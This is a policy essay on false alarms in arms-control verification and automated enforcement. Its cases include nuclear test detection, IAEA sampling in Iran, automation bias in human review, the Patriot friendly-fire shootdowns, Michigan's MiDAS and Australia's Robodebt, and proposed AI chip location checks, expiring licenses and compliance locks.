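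Satellite images have not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of one tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and found no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving visible traces. They also note that the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, a legal problem that sensors cannot solve. The United States takes the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but it is technically hard to distinguish such a reaction from a permitted experiment.

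On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives and released tracer substances in a Nevada tunnel to improve US detection of decoupled tests (NNSA, 2026). Instruments recorded the ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals and the spread of the tracers. The experiment is a sensible way to reduce misidentification because the researchers know exactly what caused each signal. Tracers may matter most, since Kitov notes that gas seeping through cracks in the rock can reveal a nuclear explosion even when its seismic signal is hidden. It is less clear how well the results will apply to China, because the Nevada tunnel is in soft volcanic rock, while Liang reports that China's past underground tests were in granite and other types of rock.

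In its announcement, the NNSA said the United States had "determined" that the 2020 event was a test conducted by China. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026), a Reuters report, called the test "alleged" and repeated China's denial. The experiment produced no new evidence about the June 2020 event. Better models might eventually allow a firmer interpretation of the old recording, but it would still come from only one station.

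### Enriched uranium in Iran

A strong signal can still be ambiguous. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths, and laboratories then measure the uranium in individual particles too small to see. In 2003 laboratories found highly enriched uranium in samples from two Iranian sites, which Iran had not admitted to making.

The IAEA correctly detected highly enriched uranium particles in samples from Iran, but there were at least three possible explanations for them. Iran might have enriched the uranium itself, imported it, or bought used equipment that was already contaminated. Iran said the particles had come on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. To test this, the IAEA needed samples from the supplier's side, because more precise measurement of the Iranian samples alone could not have shown where the particles came from. In 2005 Pakistan provided centrifuge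 components for comparison, and the agency concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. This explanation did not clear Iran, because it involved equipment and activities that Iran had concealed from inspectors for years.

In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%. Iran attributed them to unintended fluctuations while adjusting the centrifuges. Inspectors cannot tell from a few particles how much material reached that level or whether anyone intended it. After examining further information, the IAEA found Iran's account "not inconsistent" with the evidence and had no more questions about it at that stage. An enforcer with a fixed 60% limit would have correctly detected a breach of that limit and acted on it months before the IAEA reached that assessment.

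### Three inspections or seven

Inspectors can often resolve such doubts, but governments have political reasons to limit their visits. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors under a complete test ban. The Soviet Union offered three. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, and Khrushchev also believed that an American negotiator had already indicated that a few inspections would be enough, which the US government denied.

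Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number, three inspections or seven, came from a technical calculation. Each was a judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A made-up example shows why governments could not have chosen between them using science alone. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test, inspecting three at random would have had a 6% chance of reaching it, and inspecting seven a 14% chance. If other clues narrowed the list to 20, the chances would have been 15% and 35%. Whether 35% is enough depends on how much harm one hidden test would do, how strongly the risk of exposure would deter it, and what the inspectors might learn about other secrets.

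The two governments never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that the inspections had been intended for.

Daley applies the lesson to AI by imagining an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare large training runs and let monitors check them. He assumes that both governments could agree on terms. They would have to decide how many unexplained workloads to tolerate before asking for access to a data center. He argues that better software would not make that decision for them, because a program that extracts more evidence of violations from a data center's records can also extract more of its secrets.

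## What human review catches and misses

The obvious safeguard against a false alarm is to have a person check it before anyone acts. People can overrule a machine, as Petrov did when he rejected a warning that his console rated as highly reliable. But they often fail to, and their failures follow a pattern.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy justifies and to discount evidence against it. A reviewer may act on a false alarm or overlook a real problem because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject good automated advice in favor of one's own judgment.

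To correct a machine, a reviewer needs time, independent information, competence, and the authority to disagree without being punished. For the archive's data center, the reviewer needs enough days to obtain the job records, some evidence that did not come from the power meters, the skill to tell summarizing from training, and assurance of not being fired if a rejected alarm turns out to have been real. A reviewer who has only the power graph and the software's verdict has little basis for disagreeing.

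### Experiments with wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong and labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. These rates don't measure error, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

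A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), counted the errors separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it.

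The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This probably overstates their aversion to algorithms, because the number of rounds counted suggests that the figure includes people who already had the right answer and kept it.

A language model can also argue for its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered questions on physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of students on the fifth question. A model that had been right four times and then argued for a false answer persuaded 96%, although that group had only 24 students. The fifth question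 was always one the student had felt unsure about, which probably raised both figures.

Without feedback, people did not learn which models to trust. A model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Treaty inspectors would often lack feedback too, because they seldom learn for certain whether an accusation was correct. The 96% is also a reason for caution about good monitors, because people would have sound reasons to believe an AI enforcer with an excellent record, even when it made its first serious mistake.

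Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

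Training people to use AI has not stopped its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's diagnoses or ignore them. When the researchers inserted errors into the diagnoses for three of the six cases, the doctors' scores for diagnostic reasoning fell by 14 percentage points.

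### Two allied aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft within two weeks, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's inquiry report, found that the computer's criteria were very broad. They covered the many such missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the descending jet met them. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Tornado did not reply because its equipment had a fault,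 most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft and got no reply, but this added little because the computer had already based its classification partly on the lack of a reply. They could not see the wider air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used.

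The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

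On April 2 another Patriot classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to an essay published by the think tank CNAS (2017). According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the first shooting by keeping launchers on standby, so that a person had to act before the system could fire. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, and it fired. If this account is right, a person performed the required step without deciding to shoot.

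Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused any damage, and two friendly aircraft. The friendly aircraft made up 18% of all engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the false-alarm probability was about 0.005% per sortie. The predictive value, meaning the share of engagements that were against enemy missiles, was still only 82%, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

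The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended repairing the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had performed poorly in many exercises. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, more data sharing between air-defense systems, and more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to match. The existing procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews did not face one. The British review also called for a friend-or-foe check on every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. Most of these measures would give the human reviewer better information. Telling the crew to be more skeptical would not have changed the symbol on their display, the lack of a friend-or-foe reply or the one minute they had to decide.

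### Fraud findings in Michigan

The Patriot crews had a chance to intervene, but Michigan's unemployment agency largely operated without human reviewers when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The recession had strained the agency's finances, and by 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

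In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the software's decision rule, based on the plaintiffs' allegations. The software searched for discrepancies between a claimant's file and employers' records. It sometimes spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, which created apparent income in weeks without work. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and recorded fraud if no answer came within ten days. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected them from wages and tax refunds.

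According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a first review of some of them found that 93% were wrong. The agency later reviewed 62,784 findings, IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff took some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what staff contributed, but fraud findings were still unreliable when staff were involved.

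Most people who appealed a fraud finding from Michigan's automated unemployment system won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld only 8% of the findings. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not properly notified the accused, so many missed the deadline to appeal. The agency eventually refunded about $21 million.

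Compensation took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state settled for $20 million in 2022, after Michigan's Supreme Court had ruled that they could receive damages. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Not everyone wrongly accused was eligible (Michigan Public, 2022). Bridge Michigan reports that the system had flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, and that the state later acknowledged nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

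### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. From 2016, if the two did not match and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the recipient's income for every fortnight.

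Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate A$1,000 of unreported income for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and issue a demand for repayment.

Before Robodebt, officials usually investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt left recipients to find payslips, some of them several years old, and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. A reviewer who saw only the averaged figures would have confirmed the student's debt, because the arithmetic was correct. Checking the debt independently required the payslips, which the scheme had stopped collecting.

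Robodebt has no single error rate. Early on, ministers said that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing, and presented this as evidence that the checks worked. The legal defect affected far more cases, because average income does not prove what somebody earned in a given fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

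Individual appeals had exposed the problem much earlier. Members of an administrative tribunal began setting aside such debts in 2017. Decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, so other recipients could not cite them. An appeal by the department would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method for everyone else. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in 2023.

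When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The government refunded the payments, canceled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### When approval becomes a formality

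These cases are a strong argument for a "human in the loop", a person who must approve a penalty before it takes effect. This requirement would probably have stopped many of the worst findings in Michigan. Whether it is enough depends on how many false alarms the reviewer lets through.

Human review is also an imperfect test, so the base rate affects its results just as it affects the classifier's. The workload classifier from the earlier example raises 316 alarms for every 10,000 workloads, 10 of them true. Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies 90% of both the true and the false alarms, which is better than most people did in these experiments. The reviewer confirms 9 violations and about 31 false alarms, so more than three-quarters of the findings are false. For 90% of findings to be true, a reviewer who confirms every real violation would have to reject 99.6% of the false alarms.

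Reviewers do worse when they have more alarms to review. Ten people working eight hours a day could spend 15 minutes on each of those 316 alarms. If the classifier checked every workload hourly instead of daily and raised alarms at the same rate, they would have 38 seconds for each. People also check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer mistaken AI suggestions when a correction required extra work.

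An agency that takes its time over reviews can harm people whatever it eventually decides, because their benefits may stop while they wait. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site, reports that the state's unemployment agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022. About 800,000 were still open at the end of that period, and in nearly 80% of those the agency had not paid the claims.

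Short deadlines can also prevent reviewers from catching false alarms. The archive's data center, with 4,000 chips, would take about three days to reach the draft agreement's limit, but a site with 100,000 chips would take less than three hours. To stop a forbidden run at the larger site before it reached the limit, an enforcer would have to give its reviewer even less time, and nobody could obtain and check a foreign customer's contract that quickly. If the penalty applies unless the reviewer objects in time, an overloaded reviewer approves it by default.

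Finally, reviewers are under pressure to presume that the machine is right. A reviewer who rejects an alarm usually has to explain why, and will take the blame if the violation was real. One who approves a false alarm can blame the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a literature review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Years of correct alarms would therefore make a false one harder to catch. But where most alarms are false, people can learn to ignore them, as staff did at THORP.

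### Reviews that correct the machine

Human review works in some cases. The CTBTO's analysts reject more than half of the events that the software proposes. They have specialist training, the original recordings from every station, and several days to examine them, and rejecting false events is a normal part of their job. An advantage of this arrangement is that it does not depend on someone showing unusual courage, as Petrov did.

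The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected studies that looked for automation bias. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many that did find it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, who were asked, for example, to guess whether a stranger would commit another crime. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the problem for professional inspectors, although the mammogram readers were professionals doing familiar work.

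Having reviewers record their own judgment first may help. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before they saw an AI's figure. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The mammogram readers did far worse, though the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison. The AI's advice corrected 29 mistaken judgments, so it still did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make the pathologists abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

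The form of a machine's explanation also affects how well reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than a control group without AI, while those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses did no better than the control group. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 80% if they saw a list. A list gives a specialist less to check, even though it looks more open to doubt.

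Warnings can also direct attention to the doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's advice along with its general accuracy and a colored light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the advice. The light is useful only if the other models do not make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

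Reviewers of treaty alarms would still lack the feedback that taught the students to distrust a bad adviser. An inspectorate could supply some by planting false alarms among the real ones and telling reviewers afterwards how they did, much as airport security inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. It could also use the planted alarms to check whether reviewers were examining each case. Approval rates alone cannot show this, because a reviewer who approves 99% of alarms may be working with an accurate system or may have stopped checking. The planted alarms would have to resemble real mistakes, such as flagging a six-day summarizing job at full load, and reviewers would need as much time for them as for any other alarm.

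## Penalties that take effect automatically

When reviewers run out of time, the rules determine what happens to the alarms they have not examined. Some penalties take effect only if somebody decides to impose them. A *default penalty* takes effect on a set date unless somebody stops it. A *fail-closed* system is designed to stop working whenever authorization or a compliance signal is missing, even without an accusation. Some office software does this when it cannot confirm that the user has a subscription.

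Suppose a council receives 100 alarms a month, three of them true, and has time to judge 60, all correctly. The remaining 40 will contain about one violation and 39 false alarms. If penalties need a decision, one violator escapes punishment, at the expense of the other parties to the agreement. If penalties apply by default, the violator is punished, but so are 39 compliant operators. In a fail-closed system, where operators need permission to keep running, every operator whose permission does not arrive has to stop, regardless of the number of alarms. This includes operators nobody suspects, even if the office that issues the permissions is at fault.

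The accused state also has a reason to stall when a penalty needs a decision, whereas its accuser has one when the penalty applies by default. In a fail-closed system, the issuing office can stop an operator just by being slow.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Diplomats have already used a default penalty in arms control. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which ended the sanctions it had imposed on Iran since 2006. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators created a procedure, known as the *snapback*, that would restore them by default. If a state taking part in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent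 member could veto that resolution, including one that had made the complaint.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on August 28, 2025. Among other breaches, they cited Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60%, when the deal allowed 3.67%. On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 27. The Council never voted to impose them. Most of its members opposed continuing the relief, but a single veto would have been enough to end it.

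Iran, Russia and China called the notice invalid, arguing that the three European governments had not properly used the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their own commitments under the deal. Iran also argued that its extra enrichment was a lawful response to the United States, which had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in 2020. They had also offered to postpone the snapback if Iran resumed negotiations, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. The disagreement was therefore much more about who had the right to start the 30-day clock than about what Iran had enriched.

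The United States had tried to start the same clock in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and they continued as before. A legal default still depends on governments to accept the trigger and carry out the sanctions, so they can resist a trigger they consider improper. A chip that stops when a counter runs out does so without any government's agreement, so they can't resist it in the same way.

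### Measuring where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by responding quickly to a signal from a server. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. A smuggler can delay the response but cannot make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favors this method over satellite positioning, which anyone can fake with equipment costing about $200.

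A shorter paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the procedure:

1. The authority rents servers in known places, called *landmarks*, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks signal one another to learn how delay relates to distance on the real network.
3. The chip's owner opens the data center's firewall to the landmarks.
4. The chip proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer stored in the hardware.
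5. Each landmark measures the delay several times, typically 20, and keeps the shortest result.
6. Software combines the distances from several landmarks into a probable region.
7. The system repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

An innocent fault can occur at step 5. Suppose a data center near Kuala Lumpur answers a landmark in Singapore, 300 km away, in 6 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 600 km of Singapore and cannot be in China. Then a ship's anchor cuts a cable, and the internet provider reroutes the traffic through Hong Kong in both directions. Each signal now travels about 5,100 km each way, and the answer takes at least 51 milliseconds. That response time shows only that the chip is within 5,100 km of Singapore, an area that includes Beijing.

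The chip has not moved, and the measurement is correct. The mistake would be to treat "cannot confirm that the chip is in Malaysia" as "the chip is in China". Repeating the check would not help much, because an undersea cable can take weeks to repair and the readings would be similar until then. Tracing the route of the signals or calling the internet provider would reveal the detour, and the shorter paper recommends both. Nobody can ship a running server rack, so chips that kept answering every few minutes before, during and after the change have almost certainly not moved.

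Calibration also introduces errors. The proposed method uses a curve to convert delay into a maximum distance, but about 5% of the test measurements came from places farther away than the curve allows. If chips' readings had the same error rate and the errors were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of four landmarks wrongly excluded a chip's true position. One such error need not produce an alarm, because the method tolerates some bad landmarks, but a network upgrade that speeds up all the connections in a region could cause errors at several landmarks at once.

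Location precision matters most near borders. The shorter paper cites studies with typical errors of under 100 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Seoul from North Korea, which is about 50 km away.

The response to a failed check is a separate choice. IAPS describes *region locking*, which disables a chip completely if nobody can verify its location, and a milder version that limits some of the chip's abilities until the owner explains. It also suggests using the results only to decide where to send investigators. The shorter paper would allow automatic throttling or deactivation only after thorough tests of the system's accuracy and security. Until then, the Malaysian operator with the cut cable should only get a phone call.

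### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require location checks for exported chips under the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced the Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott became the last lawmaker needed to agree to include it in the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the defense bill's text on December 8, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

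The central duty in the committee's version of the Chip Security Act is for the Commerce Secretary to require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and on-site audits count. Rehman reads the Act as letting the Commerce Department choose any one of about four options, so it might not lead to electronic tracking at all.

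This duty is to detect diverted chips, not to disable them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted in 2025 that neither the original bill nor tracking by signal delay requires a "kill switch". In the data-center example, location tracking would supply a sensor reading at stage one, and a remote off switch would carry out a penalty at stage five. If tracking goes wrong, the owner has to answer questions, whereas a wrong signal to an off switch stops the owner's work. Congress would need to go well beyond the quoted duty to require a region lock, which connects location tracking to an off switch.

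Supporters see the Act mainly as a way to enforce existing rules. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, argues that the United States is in an AI arms race with China's Communist Party. An earlier text on the House Select Committee on China's website says that better detection could justify looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. This is a good argument for honest buyers if the government can resolve false alarms quickly. That may be difficult, because the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would require only about $12 million in appropriated spending through 2031, which would not pay for many investigators.

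Chipmakers have been less consistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls that Nvidia's staff told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it would require non-US "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location partly from signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging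 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no starting date and that, according to the research center CSET, such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

Nvidia still rejects off switches. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, it said they contained no kill switches or backdoors and argued against adding any. Transformer explains that tracking and backdoors raise the same problem for Nvidia, because either could lead foreign customers to distrust American chips and buy from Chinese competitors such as Huawei. That distrust has some basis, because a company that can add tracking through a firmware update might later be able to add a lock the same way.

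China opposes the Act. When lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China objects partly to the export controls themselves, which more accurate location checks would make more effective. An international agreement that included China would face a different problem, because China would want its own assurance that nobody in Washington could switch off its data centers.

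### Licenses that expire

An operating license goes further than a location check because the chip needs regular permission to keep working. In a typical design, the manufacturer builds in a secret key that proves the chip's identity and a public key for checking the licensing authority's signature. Before its current license runs out, the chip sends a request with a new random number. The authority looks up the chip's record and, if it finds no problem, signs a license that contains the chip's identity, the random number and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature and the number, which prevents an operator from reusing an old license. If no valid license arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

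An operator who expects a shutdown order can defeat an ordinary off switch by unplugging the cable that would carry the order. If the chips need a license that expires, unplugging the cable also prevents renewal, so the chips stop when the current license expires.

The chip cannot distinguish a violation from an accident. If an excavator cuts the data center's internet connection, the license expires just as it would if the authority had refused to renew it. A mistake by the authority can have the same effect on every site at once. If the authority replaces its signing key and forgets to send the new public key to the chips, they will reject valid licenses. Competent organizations make this kind of mistake. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the telecommunications company Ericsson cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2 for most of a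 day.

A false alarm leaves a record that somebody can dispute, but a failed license renewal may leave the operator with no accusation to answer. The operator must first find out whether the authority refused the license or never received the request. A signed refusal with a stated reason would make that clear, but only if the connection still works.

### Chips that refuse unapproved work

A *compliance lock* controls what a chip computes rather than whether it may run at all. The tamper-resistant processor that Aarne and Petrie discuss could enforce one. One version works from a list of approved programs. The operator submits a program, and the authority examines it and signs its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program's contents. Each time somebody starts a job, the processor recalculates the fingerprint and refuses to run the job unless the result matches the signed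 fingerprint.

Even a tiny change to a program produces a completely different fingerprint. If the archive's contractor installs a security update on the second day, the chips will stop, even though they would be summarizing the same documents with the same model. The authority can reduce such failures by approving routine updates in advance, but an operator who needs to fix a dangerous flaw within hours may have to choose between fixing it and staying online.

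The other version applies a general rule to whatever the chip is running. The processor might count the operations in a job and stop it at 10^24 unless the operator has a training permit. A processor that checked only the count would stop the archive's summaries, so it also has to identify whether the job is training. Any errors in that classification, such as those of the workload classifier in the earlier example, become stoppages.

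A list of approved programs will mostly stop harmless work that has changed slightly, while a general rule will stop harmless work that resembles something forbidden. The list is easier to audit because an operator can check in advance whether a program will run. But it also requires the authority to examine far more programs, and permitted jobs cannot start while they wait for review.

### When the license server fails

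Designers can soften a fail-closed system with a *grace period*, during which chips keep working after their license has expired. In a hypothetical case, a cluster of 100,000 chips renews all its licenses at midnight. Just before then, a faulty software update takes down the license server, and engineers need 36 hours to restore it. Without a grace period, the whole cluster sits idle until the server is back. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, this costs $7.2 million, not counting the losses of customers who depended on the cluster.

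A longer grace period reduces that loss, but it also gives a violator more time. If the authority suspects a cluster of secret training, it might refuse to renew the cluster's license. It could end the grace period as soon as an operator receives a signed refusal, but a violator would disconnect the cluster to block the refusal. A dishonest operator therefore has to get the same grace period as one with a broken connection.

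The table compares the two costs, using the computing rates behind the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At those rates, 100,000 chips reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 2.8 hours, and 4,000 chips reach it in about 70 hours.

| Grace period | Wrongful shutdown in a 36-hour outage | Computing a violator completes with 100,000 chips | Computing a violator completes with 4,000 chips |
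|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 hours | none | none |
| 2 hours | 34 hours | 0.7 times the limit | 0.03 times the limit |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 8.6 times the limit | 0.3 times the limit |
| 48 hours | none | 17 times the limit | 0.7 times the limit |
| 7 days | none | 60 times the limit | 2.4 times the limit |

At the smaller site, a 48-hour grace period is long enough to outlast the outage but too short for a forbidden run. No grace period meets both conditions at the larger site. A single grace period for all data centers would either leave large clusters open to abuse or shut down small ones for no benefit.

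A short grace period is still useful for a large cluster, because most outages are probably brief. If a cluster has nine one-hour outages and one 36-hour outage in a year, it loses 45 hours without a grace period. With a two-hour grace period it loses 34 hours, all during the long outage. The figures are also somewhat optimistic from the designer's point of view, because a violator may have begun training while its license was still valid and would then need only part of the grace period to finish.

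Backup servers can shorten the long outage if they do not share its cause. Two servers that install the same faulty update will fail together, like the missile-warning displays that depended on one computer. A cruder but possibly more reliable backup is to have inspectors carry signed licenses into the building on a storage device. The draft agreement would already put inspectors in declared facilities, but for a cluster that can reach the limit in three hours, they would have to be nearby at all times.

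### Slowing, exempting and sharing control

Slowing a cluster down is usually a better response to a missing license than shutting it off. If the large cluster ran at a tenth of its normal speed after its license expired, a violator would need 28 hours instead of 2.8 to reach the limit, but honest customers would still lose 90% of the cluster's output. IAPS mentions a more selective option, which is to cap how fast chips exchange data with each other. This would hamper training but leave the archive's summaries almost unaffected. The cap cannot be very low, because the largest models run on several chips that have to communicate, and a determined violator would look for ways to train within it. It would also nearly halt approved training runs, so a false alarm would mostly harm companies with permits.

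Governments will want exemptions for hospitals, emergency services and power grids. An exemption for a whole data center would be easy to abuse, since an operator could add one hospital to its customers and exempt 100,000 chips. Exempting a small, separate group of chips is safer. At the same computing rates, 400 exempt chips would take 29 days to reach the limit, so in two weeks without a license they could complete only about half of a forbidden run. Such an exemption protects essential services during most outages, but operators must decide in advance which services are essential and keep them on those chips.

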